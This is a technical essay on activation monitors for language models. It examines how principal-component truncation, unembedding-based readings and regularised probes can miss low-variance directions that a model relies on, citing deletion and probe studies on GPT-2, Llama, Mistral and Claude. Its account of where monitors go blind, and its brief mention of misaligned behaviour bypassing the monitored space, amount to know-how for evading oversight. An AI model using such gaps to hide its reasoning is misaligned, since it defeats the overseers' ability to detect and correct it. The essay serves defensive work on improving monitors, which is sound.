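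How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. In networks with two easy and two hard features, one of each kind was on in half the examples and the other in only a tenth. The rare features explained less variance, although the network's outputs were correct for all four. The researchers suggest that common features get more training updates and so are learned earlier. Part of the effect is probably arithmetic. A feature that is on with probability p contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance, where D is the distance between the average activations with the feature on and off. For the same D, this is 0.25D² when p is one half and 0.09D² when p is one tenth.

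This arithmetic could matter more for a monitor than how the model learns. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the difference between harmful and harmless requests contributes about 1/250 of the variance it would in a balanced sample with the same separation. Principal components calculated from ordinary traffic could easily omit that difference. Calculating them from a balanced sample would avoid this particular problem.

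Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to read a string of letters and report eight of its features one at a time, in an order that varied between datasets. Features reported earlier tended to explain more of the variance in the activations just before the output. But the measurements came from a different output position for each feature, so they don't show whether features compete for variance within a single activation.

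These biases can also affect a probe that reads the whole activation. The researchers fitted new linear and nonlinear classifiers on the activations of trained MLPs to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. They then tested the classifiers on examples where the two features disagreed. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when both were only weakly related to the label, but relied more on the easy one when both were strongly related to it. A probe for harm might similarly rely on an easy feature that correlates with harm, such as the topic of a request.

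### How general the pattern is

The networks were trained without a monitor, and the loss depended only on correct answers, so nothing rewarded them for making a feature faint. These experiments therefore show that a necessary feature can be faint enough to be overlooked even when there is no incentive to hide it. They can't show whether a model would hide a feature deliberately, because the networks had no reason to hide one and no information about who might be monitoring them.

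The easy feature doesn't always dominate, even in small networks. The gap between the features was larger in deeper MLPs, while width made little difference. MLPs trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, sometimes encoded the hard feature slightly more strongly by the end of training. Earlier, when they already answered the hard question with 90 to 95% accuracy, the easy feature still dominated. Lampinen and colleagues expect large models to resemble this earlier stage, since developers rarely train them to full convergence. The easy feature dominated more consistently in the transformers.

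Image networks were less predictable. Simple convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest feature of the objects in the pictures. ResNets, which carry each layer's input forward much as a transformer's residual stream does, favoured shape, although they had learned colour first. When the pictures also contained other objects, ResNets favoured colour and texture instead. It would be hard to predict from these results which features take up little variance in a large language model, or how little they take up.

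### When variance should match importance

The answers a network gives do not determine how much variance each feature gets. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work this out for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions. Such a network computes W₂W₁x from an input x, and for any invertible matrix Q,

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁).

Shrinking a feature's hidden signal by a factor of 100 and enlarging its output weight by the same factor does not change a network's answers. Braun and colleagues use this freedom to arrange a network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant.

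The freedom disappears if the network has to withstand small random errors in its weights. The best solution then minimises the squared size of the hidden activations plus the squared size of the output weights. For a single feature with hidden size a and output weight w, where aw = 1, the sum a² + w² is smallest at a = w = 1. Two independent outputs of equal size would therefore get equal hidden variance. Requiring the network to withstand noise in its inputs, or to generalise well, doesn't impose this constraint.

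Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, give a more direct argument that variance should follow importance. Let h be a layer's activation and g the gradient of the loss with respect to it (with its sign reversed), which measures how much a small change in h would affect the loss. Let H and G be the averages of hhᵀ and ggᵀ over the training data. With the mean subtracted, the eigenvalues of H are the activation spectrum. During training, noisy gradients tend to expand H, while weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights, contracts it. Once H has stopped changing on average,

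z(E[ghᵀ] + E[hgᵀ]) + ηz²G = 2γH,

where E is an average over the data, η is the learning rate, γ the strength of weight decay and z the mean squared length of the layer's input. If the weights have also settled at a minimum, the terms in the bracket line up with the other two and H becomes proportional to G. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would then have a tenth of the typical gradient. Ziyin and colleagues present this as a justification for studying a layer's largest principal components.

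The proof covers fully connected layers and assumes that activations and gradients have roughly constant lengths. Its requirements are also hard to meet together, because they imply that the weight updates stop varying, which rarely happens when training on small batches. Ziyin and colleagues therefore expect power laws to replace the relation in many layers, especially early ones. In a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters, the variances of the attention outputs grew with the cube of the gradient variances in the first layer, with the square in the second, and in proportion from the third on. Under the cubic relation, a direction with half the gradient variance of another has only an eighth of its activation variance, so choosing which directions to discard by activation variance would greatly exaggerate differences in importance.

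If every alignment in the theory holds perfectly, all the directions that the layer uses have the same variance, and the rest have none. A monitor that kept fewer components than the layer uses would have no basis for choosing which of those directions to keep.

In the MLPs, the hard feature had about a tenth of the other feature's variance and the network was more sensitive to changes in it, whereas proportionality would make the network less sensitive. This doesn't refute the theory, because the basic networks fell outside its conditions. They trained on all examples at every step with a small learning rate, so there was little of the noise the theory depends on. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), a study of which directions the language model GPT-2 can do without, defines importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity. If sensitivity is the squared effect on the output, the two MLP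 features are about equally important, as they should be.

It isn't clear that meeting the theory's conditions would close the gap. Lampinen and colleagues report that the biases generally persist under weight decay. In the MLPs, the gap was somewhat larger when training started from smaller weights, which often leads networks towards solutions with small weights overall. A direct test would be to train the two-feature network on small batches with strong weight decay until its activations stopped changing on average, then measure the variances again.

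### Important features in an image classifier

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), Fel, Béthune and colleagues, including Lampinen and Hermann, studied ResNet50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They split the penultimate layer's activations into 10,000 features and scored each feature's complexity by how well linear probes could read it from successive layers. Simple features, such as sky and grass, are readable in early layers, while complex ones, such as whiskers and insect legs, become readable only near the last layers.

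A feature's importance here is its average contribution to the score of the predicted class, where the contribution is the feature's value multiplied by its weight. After one pass through the training data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. After 90 passes, the important features tended to be simple. If simple features also have the most variance, as they did in most of the MLPs, a monitor that keeps the high-variance directions will usually keep much of what the classifier relies on.

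This doesn't contradict the MLP experiments, in which the researchers made both features equally necessary. ImageNet features all serve the same classification, so the network can rely on whichever is easiest to use. Some of the relation may also come from how Fel and colleagues measured it. They score how readable a feature is at a layer by multiplying its variance by the share of that variance the probe predicts. A feature with little variance therefore tends to score as more complex, and with ordinary weights it also contributes less to the class score. They say that most features have a variance near 1, which would limit the problem. The method that extracts the features also minimises squared error, so it could miss those with little variance.

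Fel and colleagues removed the classifier's features in order of complexity, starting with the most complex. Accuracy fell noticeably, although few of those features mattered much on their own. They call these features "support features" and compare the result with earlier work on pruning, which found that removing seemingly unimportant parts of a network mainly hurt its accuracy on rare items.

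## Deletion experiments: what breaks when quiet directions are removed

Fel and colleagues removed features from an image classifier to see how much its accuracy depended on them. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model without knowing what any direction in its activations encodes. They choose some directions to keep, replace the rest of the activation with zero or with its average over many texts, and let the later layers run on the result. If the columns of U are the kept directions (at right angles to each other, with length 1) and μ is the average activation, the altered activation is

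x′ = μ + UUᵀ(x − μ).

Researchers then measure how much worse the model predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 47 is about as uncertain as one choosing evenly among 47 tokens.

### GPT-2 without its quiet directions

Samuel Salfati ran this kind of test for *Variance Is Not Importance*, using a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers, or blocks, and 768-dimensional activations. He kept only the first principal components of the residual stream at blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

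| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

In the third row, the 512 deleted directions held only about 0.1% of the variance, yet deleting them tripled perplexity. In a real language model, as in the toy network, the share of variance retained is therefore a poor guide to how much useful information remains.

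Salfati draws a stronger conclusion, that high-variance directions are almost completely uncorrelated with the directions that predict the model's output. The table doesn't show this, because it doesn't compare them with random directions. Keeping eight random directions out of 768 would presumably ruin the model too.

His other evidence comes from Mistral 7B, a larger model with 4,096-dimensional activations. He used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in a middle block that best predict the activations in the last block. The best 128 had only 4% overlap with the first 128 principal components, close to the roughly 3% (128/4,096) expected between two random sets of 128 directions. But they predicted the last block only 23% better than the principal components did, which suggests that the principal components still contained much of the relevant information.

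The deletion also covered six blocks in a row, so damage from one block carried over to the next. The later blocks received activations unlike those in training, and then lost more directions. Such errors can build up quickly. In another of Salfati's experiments, replacing one block of Mistral with a linear approximation raised perplexity by 1.7, while replacing five in sequence raised it by 151. A truncated monitor usually reads one layer and doesn't disturb the model, so the table probably overstates how much information the quiet directions of any single layer contain. The evaluation also used only 16 samples from one dataset.

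### Loud directions that later layers barely read

Two of GPT-2's 768 components held 90% of the variance after block 3. Concentration this extreme usually comes from outliers, a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest. A monitor could then keep 95% of the variance by keeping the outliers and very little else, so the share of variance it keeps means little.

We can roughly correct for outliers by setting aside the first eight components. The other 760 held about 5% of the variance, and keeping 256 components in total removed only 0.1 percentage points of that, or roughly 2% of the variance outside the top eight. Losing this 2% at each of six blocks still tripled perplexity, so outliers explain why the first row of the table looks so dramatic, but they don't fully explain the third.

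*Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) studied such outliers in three Llama models and one Qwen model. Each model had between five and ten coordinates with unusually large values, which reached about 3,900 in the largest model. The attention and feed-forward blocks kept adding to these coordinates, but they were among the coordinates the blocks read most weakly. In the attention matrix that selects which content to copy between tokens, their squared weight was about 28 to 43% of the average at the layer where the matrix read them least. A weight of that size can still have an effect when applied to a value in the thousands.

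The pattern seems robust. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained versions of one model in which a particular matrix could not ignore any coordinate, other parts of the model ignored the outliers instead, and perplexity barely changed.

Many of these outliers help the model handle the first token of a text, where attention heads place excess attention, forming an "attention sink". *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that removing the directions associated with attention sinks shrank the largest principal component of the attention outputs in most layers. Part of what principal component analysis ranks first is therefore a mechanism for managing attention that carries little information about the text.

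*Variance Is Not Importance* calculates a component's importance by multiplying its variance by its sensitivity. Salfati estimated sensitivity by adding noise along each principal component, with a size of 1% of the activation's length, and measuring how much the next token's log-probability changed. He found roughly the same sensitivity for all 768 components. Importance should therefore be roughly proportional to variance, and the first eight components should have about 95% of the total importance. Keeping only those eight should then have left a working model, but perplexity rose to 3,441.

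The paper instead concludes that importance is spread broadly, which doesn't follow from the formula and the measurement together. One possible explanation is that the effect of a small nudge is a poor guide to the effect of deleting a whole component. Another is averaging over tokens. If most of an outlier's variance comes from the first token, adding noise along the same direction at hundreds of other tokens is a poor test of whether the model depends on the outlier. The formula may still be a reasonable first approximation, but only if it allows sensitivity to differ between directions.

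### The dark directions of Llama 2

Cancedda deleted directions according to the unembedding spectrum instead of the activation spectrum. He thought a model might keep information that matters over long stretches of text in the "dark" directions, the weakest 5% of the unembedding spectrum, where it would hardly interfere with the choice of the next word.

He split the directions into 20 equal bands, deleted some bands after one layer at a time, and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. In Llama 2 13B, deleting the darkest band after an early layer raised the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions. When he filtered only what the feed-forward block in layer 3 wrote, the loss stayed high until he restored the last 5% of directions.

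To find out what the band was for, he replaced the deleted part of each activation with the corresponding part from another text at the same position. This gives every token except the first a signal from the wrong text. The first token is the same special marker in every text, so its activation is the same too. With the swap, the sharp rise in loss associated with the darkest band disappeared, though the swap should have been harmful if the dark band held content about the text. The rise came back when he deleted the band at the first token only.

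The band therefore mainly supported the attention sink at the first token. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention even when no token is useful, and without the sink, heads copy content they should not. When Cancedda disrupted the sink after layer 3, the model responded to a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska with strings of repeated fragments. When he preserved the dark band and deleted 10% of the other directions, the model wrote a coherent paragraph about grizzlies.

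With the sink intact, deleting 25% of the directions after layer 12 (1,280 of 5,120) raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Perplexity rose from about 12 to 15.5, which is noticeable but far from collapse.

The swap doesn't fully rule out hidden content. It preserves anything that depends only on a token's position, and a signal that mattered for only a few of the 13,268 tokens would barely change the average.

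### Changing confidence without changing the word

Some language models regulate their confidence with signals that, like Cancedda's dark vector, can be large in the activation but produce only a small result when multiplied by the output matrix.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines "entropy neurons", units in the last feed-forward block that have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the token scores. These neurons write into the effective null space of the unembedding matrix, a small set of directions that the matrix multiplies by nearly zero. In GPT-2, this space makes up about 12 of the model's 768 dimensions.

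These neurons work through layer normalisation, a step just before the output that rescales the activation to a standard size. Suppose the useful part of an activation has length 1, and an entropy neuron adds a component of length √3 at right angles to it. The total length becomes √(1 + 3) = 2, so normalisation halves the useful part. The added component contributes nothing to the token scores directly, but halving the useful part halves the differences between them. If two candidate tokens had scores of 2 and 0, the first would still be the more likely, but its probability would fall from 88% to 73%.

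Stolfo and colleagues separated this route from the direct one by fixing neurons at their average values, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it constant. The two results were about the same for randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for entropy neurons, where the direct effect was in some cases only a small fraction of the total. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When a text repeats itself, these neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue, which limits its loss when the repetition stops.

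Later work has found similar effects. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied features that sparse autoencoders extract from the same kind of null space. Suppressing some of these features changed the spread of the model's predictions much more than suppressing random features did, while suppressing others had a negligible effect. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), suppressing entropy neurons was more likely than suppressing random neurons to change whether models answered from the text in the prompt or from knowledge stored in their weights.

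A tool that interprets activations through the output matrix could miss all of this, but a probe on the full activation wouldn't have that limitation.

### Small differences between likely words

The unembedding's weakest directions also carry text-specific content, at least in the last activation before the output. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu replaced each text's component in the weakest 5% of directions with the average over other texts, which leaves any constant signal in place. Xu then compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length, so a larger effect couldn't come from a larger change.

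The changes in the weakest directions moved the token scores less than the random changes did, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. They also replaced the model's top choice in 25 to 48% of texts, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes.

The explanation lies in which scores move. After "She poured the milk into the", a model might be torn between "cup" and "glass". If a change adds δₜ to the score of token t, the total movement of the scores is

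D = Σ δₜ²

once any shift common to all tokens has been subtracted. For small changes, the effect on the prediction is approximately

F = ½ Σ pₜ(δₜ − δ̄)²,

where pₜ is the probability of token t and δ̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half, and a change raises one score by ε and lowers the other by ε. Then D is 2ε² and F is ε²/2. The same change to two wildly implausible tokens gives the same D, but F is almost zero. The output matrix reads the weakest directions faintly because the vocabulary as a whole hardly differs along them. The few tokens that are plausible in a given context often do.

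Xu also replaced the weak-direction component of one text's activations with that of a second text, chosen so that the model's top prediction for the second text was its runner-up for the first. In nine of the ten models, this shifted the balance between the first text's two leading candidates towards the second text's top prediction, and did so more than random replacements of the same length. Randomly paired texts showed no such selective effect. The weakest directions therefore contain some information about which word should come next, and the model uses it. This is compatible with Cancedda's swaps within the network, which pointed mainly to the attention sink, because the two results concern different points in the computation.

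The average effect comes from a minority of texts. In the median text, deleting the weak directions raised the loss about as much as deleting random ones, and the worst-affected tenth of texts accounted for most of the extra increase. This may be why two earlier studies that Xu discusses found that deleting the weakest directions left task accuracy or the ranking of top tokens largely unchanged. When Xu repeated one of those deletions on Llama 3.1 8B, the top token stayed first in 47% of texts, compared with 68% after equally large random deletions.

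Near the end of the network, the weakest 5% of directions held on average 1.5 to 6.6 times their proportional share of the activation variance, or roughly 7 to 33% of the total, so they were not the low-variance directions that a truncated monitor discards. Xu also deleted an equal number of the highest-variance directions, and this changed predictions 2 to 7.6 times as much as random changes of the same length. Keeping the high-variance directions at this layer therefore preserves much of what the model uses.

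Xu's compression tests also support the idea behind Salfati's formula, that variance and sensitivity have to be considered together. Dropping the output matrix's weakest directions hurt predictions more than dropping random ones. A method that used both the matrix and the variance of the activations did much better, and in most models it slightly outperformed a ranking based directly on each direction's effect on the prediction.

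### Ten per cent of the variance

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Anthropic's researchers looked for the parts of an activation that influence what a model might say later, including things it never ends up saying. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works by measuring what small changes do. They take an activation at layer ℓ and token t, calculate how a small change in it would alter the final activation at that token and every later one, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

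J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for t′ ≥ t.

Here h is the residual stream, and the derivative is a matrix with one row and one column for each dimension. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. An activation far along the direction for "spider" tends to make the model more likely to output "spider", now or later. Averaging over prompts separates this general tendency from how a concept is used in one particular text. The older logit lens skips J_ℓ and applies the unembedding matrix directly to middle-layer activations, which works less well early in the network.

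Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a typical token. The "J-space" is the set of activations that can be built by adding a small number of these directions with positive weights. The J-space contents never explained more than 10% of the activation variance beyond what an equal number of random directions could explain.

To test whether this small part matters, the researchers built concept vectors without using the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. For questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the J-space part held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. Replacing that part with the corresponding part of another concept (spider with ant, say) changed the model's answer to the one implied by the new concept in 61% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder did so in 28%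 of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed. Most of the variance in these concept vectors therefore had little direct effect on the answers.

However, this isn't evidence about the lowest-variance directions. The J-space is a sparse selection from a very large set of directions, and that set spans most of the residual stream in the layers where it is active. If 25 directions share 10% of the variance at a token, each has 0.4% on average, which is about 20 times the share of an average direction in a model with 5,120 dimensions. But rare concepts add little variance over a large dataset, so a truncated monitor might keep only part of the J-space. The experiments don't show how much.

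The rest of the network responds more strongly to these directions than to others. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplified them up to about ten times as much as random directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to them as to ordinary patterns.

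### What Claude loses, and what it keeps

The researchers then suppressed the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by deleting the activation's components along the ten most active lens directions at every token, over a range of layers. They kept any direction whose token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would affect the model's reasoning more than its choice of next token.

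Accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero under the heaviest suppression. The model's summaries, translations, analogies, sonnets and answers to trivia questions became worse than those of the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But it still classified sentiment, judged whether sentences were grammatical, extracted answers from passages and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Most next-word predictions on ordinary text changed much less than the answers to multi-step questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

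Because the deletion covered many layers, it could have the same problem as Salfati's, with damage accumulating from one layer to the next. The selective losses make that explanation less likely, since general damage should also have affected fluency and classification.

The abilities that survived matter just as much for monitoring. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the passage's language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Some other part of the activations must have held the passage's language in a form that the model could use for writing.

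In another test, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in the right places, which requires keeping track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens while it was continuing the text, and changing the number directions didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and changing them changed the answer. A monitor that read only the J-space would have missed the count the model was using to break lines. The researchers acknowledge that a misaligned behaviour might also bypass the J-space if the model had practised it enough.

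## Probe studies: where concepts lie and what a narrower probe loses

A monitor needs far less of an activation to recognise one property than a model needs to predict text well, so a small part of the activation might be enough for the monitor even if it isn't enough for the model. Some probe studies test this by finding which directions a concept occupies. Others compare probes that read the whole activation with probes that read part of it.

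### Concept directions against a random baseline

Acharya and colleagues looked for 27 word-level concepts in 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Ten of the concepts are verb forms, and the rest are other grammatical contrasts, relations of meaning and pairs of languages. For each concept, they collected 4 to 228 pairs of words that differ in that concept, subtracted one word's final-layer activation from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a single direction. They also extracted directions with sparse autoencoders and linear probes to check whether the subtraction itself produced the result.

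They then split each concept direction's squared length among the directions of the unembedding spectrum, ordered from strongest to weakest. For each k, they compared the first k directions' share of the concept's squared length with their share of the spectrum's total variance. If the two shares always matched, a plot of the first against the second would follow the diagonal. In all 17 models the average curve for the concepts fell below the diagonal, so the weaker directions held a larger share of the concepts' squared length than of the variance. The summary score, which is negative for such a curve, averaged −0.28.

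But a random direction also falls below the diagonal. Its squared length is spread evenly, so about 10% lies in the strongest tenth of the directions. In Llama 3.2 3B, that tenth holds 32% of the variance, so the random direction's curve is at 10% where the diagonal is at 32%. This gap exists only because the spectrum is steep. Random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.28 in these models, and any collection of arbitrary vectors would have scored below zero in all 17.

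In 13 of the 17 models, the concepts leaned further towards the weak end of the spectrum than random directions of the same length did. The exceptions were Mistral 7B, OLMoE and the two Llama 3.2 models. The average difference was 0.08, so about 0.20 of the original 0.28 came from the shape of the spectrum and not from the concepts.

The sparse autoencoder and linear probe results add less support than they seem to, because the significance tests for both use the diagonal as the baseline. In Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, the probe directions scored −0.185 and random directions scored −0.175.

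The lean also seems to arise inside the network. It was close to zero for the vectors that enter the first layer and clearly negative after that layer. In the unembedding matrix, the difference between the rows for two paired words leaned the other way, towards the strong end, in the four models where Acharya and colleagues compared it with random pairs of tokens. A monitor that took its concept directions from the unembedding matrix could therefore check the wrong part of the activations.

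### What a tenth of the directions can read

Where a concept direction points doesn't show how much a reader loses by ignoring part of the activation. Acharya and colleagues tested this with parts of speech. They trained probes to sort 6,585 English words into 13 classes, such as noun and verb, using only the strongest or only the weakest directions of the unembedding spectrum. These were the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

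| Directions kept | Strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| 10% | 64.1% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 70.3% | 69.0% |
| All | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The strongest tenth of the directions holds 27.5% of the spectrum's variance and the weakest tenth holds 1.8%, yet probes on the two differ in accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. A probe on a random set of the same size reached 60.2%. The number of directions mattered much more than which ones were used. Results were similar in the other seven models, where full-width probes reached 78 to 86% and the probe on each tenth scored far lower. The strongest tenth did slightly better than the weakest in six of the eight models and slightly worse in the two Qwen 2.5 models.

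Part-of-speech information is therefore widely spread. A narrow probe loses some of it whichever directions it reads, which is a milder failure than the total loss in the thousand-direction example. However, each tenth still contains several hundred directions, and the tenths are ordered by the unembedding spectrum, so one can't predict from the table how well a probe would do on the first ten principal components of the activations.

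Information about language is even more redundant. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the same maths problems in eleven languages. They used the average activation for each language to estimate up to ten directions that distinguish the languages, then removed those directions. At selected middle layers, probes trained before the removal fell from near-perfect accuracy to between 24 and 36% in three of the models. Probes trained after the removal still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time, so the information was still there.

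### When a few components are enough

Several studies have found that truncation barely affects probe performance. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones in Twitter and Reddit posts. The probes mostly used only the first 64 principal components of activations with thousands of dimensions, taken from models including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Using the full activations instead changed AUROC by less than one percentage point.

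However, they report this comparison only for the difference-of-means probe, which would barely use a low-variance signal even if truncation kept it. This probe weights each direction by the distance between the two class means along it. Suppose the means lie 4 apart along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, and 0.2 apart along another with a standard deviation of 0.01. The gap between the average scores is 4² + 0.2² = 16.04, and the spread is about 40. Dividing the gap by the spread gives a d′ of 0.401, compared with 0.400 without the low-variance direction. The best linear probe on both directions would reach 20. A tiny loss from truncation could therefore mean that the discarded components hold no information about the concept, or only that this kind of probe gives them little weight.

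*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) gives firmer evidence, because its probes learn their weights from labels. On several benchmarks, they performed almost identically with 100 components and with the full activation. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), peak accuracy stayed within five percentage points as the number of components ranged from 4 to 64. That test didn't include the full activation, so components beyond the first 64 might still have improved accuracy.

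The older *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) goes further, keeping only one coordinate. It fine-tuned eight small models on five two-way classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, then classified examples by setting a threshold on the coordinate with the highest variance. In GPT-2, accuracy on sentiment fell from 91.8% to 91.7%, and the average drop in accuracy over the five tasks was 2.85%. In BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, accuracy fell by between 16 and 19%. On one task, BERT's highest-variance coordinate did badly, but using its fifth-highest lowered accuracy by only 0.56%.

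Fine-tuning probably explains much of this. Training a model to separate two classes can make the difference between them one of the largest sources of variance in its activations, and principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance. A monitor can't rely on this effect when it targets a property the model was never trained to report.

### When the loudest directions miss the property

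The clearest failure again involves language. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, trained probes to identify which of ten languages a text was in. One probe read the principal components that account for 98% of the variance, and another read the rest. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, the probe on the 98% did no better than chance across many consecutive layers. The probe on the remaining 2% was right 96 to 99% of the time.

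In the layers that Holmström and colleagues examined most closely, just two components held 98% of the variance, much as two outlier-dominated components held 90% in GPT-2. In XGLM and OPT, whose variance is less concentrated, the 98% rule kept hundreds or thousands of components and the reversal did not occur. Further training can also change how many components the rule keeps. In the smallest BLOOM model, it kept 20 at the examined layer before instruction tuning and two afterward.

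Holmström and colleagues describe language information as having moved to the discarded directions. It may instead have stayed where it was while the signal along two other directions grew much stronger, putting them at the top of the ranking. Either way, someone who looked only at the retained components would wrongly conclude that these models no longer distinguish languages in their middle layers.

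Keeping a few more components might have been enough. Punglia and colleagues also removed the highest-variance directions, chosen without language labels, and the accuracy of existing language probes again fell sharply in three models, including Qwen3 8B. Those probes had evidently relied on high-variance directions. But every problem in that dataset appeared in eleven languages, and all the activations came from the last token of the prompt, so language was unusually likely to account for much of the variance.

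*H-Probes* (2026) shows a milder loss. It looks for tree structures in the activations of models working through a tree step by step. Ten components held about 90% of the variance in most layers, but the probes' estimates were substantially better with 50 components than with 10.

### Why the data decide

Much of the disagreement is due to the data. A rare property adds little variance, as in Lampinen and colleagues' small networks. A truncated monitor is likely to keep the direction that separates the classes only if that direction has more variance than the last component the monitor keeps.

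Suppose the class means lie 4 apart, the standard deviation within each class is 0.5, and the last retained component has a variance of 1. If half the examples in a dataset have the property, the variance along the direction is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, so the monitor keeps the direction. If only one example in 1,000 has the property, the variance is about 0.27, so the monitor drops it. Only the sample used to fit the components differs between the two cases; the model, the concept and the d′ of 8 are the same.

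Yao and colleagues fitted their components separately to each dataset, and 47% and 63% of the questions in those datasets were rhetorical. The posts were also fairly uniform, so there were few other large differences to take up the top 64 components. A mixture of code, recipes and legal advice would raise the variance of the 64th component, so a property would have to account for more variance to be included. The components also changed with the source. Matching components from the Twitter and Reddit data had an average cosine similarity near zero, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

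A result such as "64 components are enough" is therefore specific to the concept, model and dataset tested. Developers who want to truncate a monitor would need to fit its components on a sample rich in the behaviour they care about, then compare the truncated monitor with a full-width probe on realistic traffic. This is easy for rhetorical questions, but no such sample exists for a behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

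### Regularisation as soft truncation

A probe that receives the whole activation can still behave as if someone had truncated it. Ridge regression, the simplest form of L2 regularisation, chooses weights w for activations x and labels y = ±1 by minimising

average of (y − w·x)² + α|w|²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Along a principal component with variance λ, the penalty multiplies the weight that the probe would otherwise have had by

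λ/(λ + α).

With α = 1, a component with variance 100 keeps 99% of its weight, one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%, and one with variance 0.0101 keeps 1%. Truncation multiplies each weight by one or zero, whereas ridge regression shrinks the weights gradually as the variance λ falls past α. Logistic probes, the kind most monitors use, follow the ridge pattern only approximately.

Shrinking a weight isn't harmful in itself. If the quiet direction with variance 0.0101 were the only one, a weight a hundred times smaller would make every score a hundred times smaller. The order of the scores would stay the same, so AUROC would too, and the developer would only need to move the threshold.

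The penalty does damage when it shrinks the quiet direction's weight but leaves the weights of louder directions almost unchanged. Suppose there are also ten directions with variance 100 that are unrelated to the label. In a training set of 1,000 examples, each will correlate with the label by about 0.03 by chance. Without a penalty, the quiet direction predicts the labels so well that the probe gives the loud directions almost no weight, and d′ stays close to 20. With α = 1, the gap between the two classes' scores along the quiet direction shrinks to about 0.02, while the ten loud directions together add noise of about 0.1. As a result, d′ falls to 0.2, an AUROC of about 0.56.

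Chance correlations shrink with more training examples, or with fewer or weaker loud directions. A loud direction that correlates with the label for a real but misleading reason, such as topic, is a worse problem, because more examples of the same kind won't remove the correlation.

*RAPTOR* (2026) trains ridge-regularised logistic probes, choosing the strength of the penalty on held-out examples separately for each model, layer and concept. It also rescales every coordinate to the same variance, so that a few high-variance coordinates don't dominate the choice. Rescaling works if the high-variance directions line up with single coordinates, as outliers often do. If each direction is spread across all the coordinates, the coordinates already have about the same variance, so rescaling them does little to raise the variance of a low-variance direction relative to the others.

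### A probe can point where the evidence isn't

Weak regularisation brings a different problem, because a probe's largest weights can then fall on directions that supply little of the evidence. An unpenalised linear probe weights each independent direction by the distance between the class means divided by the variance. For example, a loud direction with a distance of 40 and a standard deviation of 10 has a d′ of 4 and gets a weight of 40/100 = 0.4. A quiet direction with a distance of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a d′ of only 0.4 but gets a weight of 0.04/0.01 = 4. About 99% of the weight vector's squared length therefore lies along the quiet direction, although the loud direction supplies 99% of the squared d′ and so nearly all the evidence.

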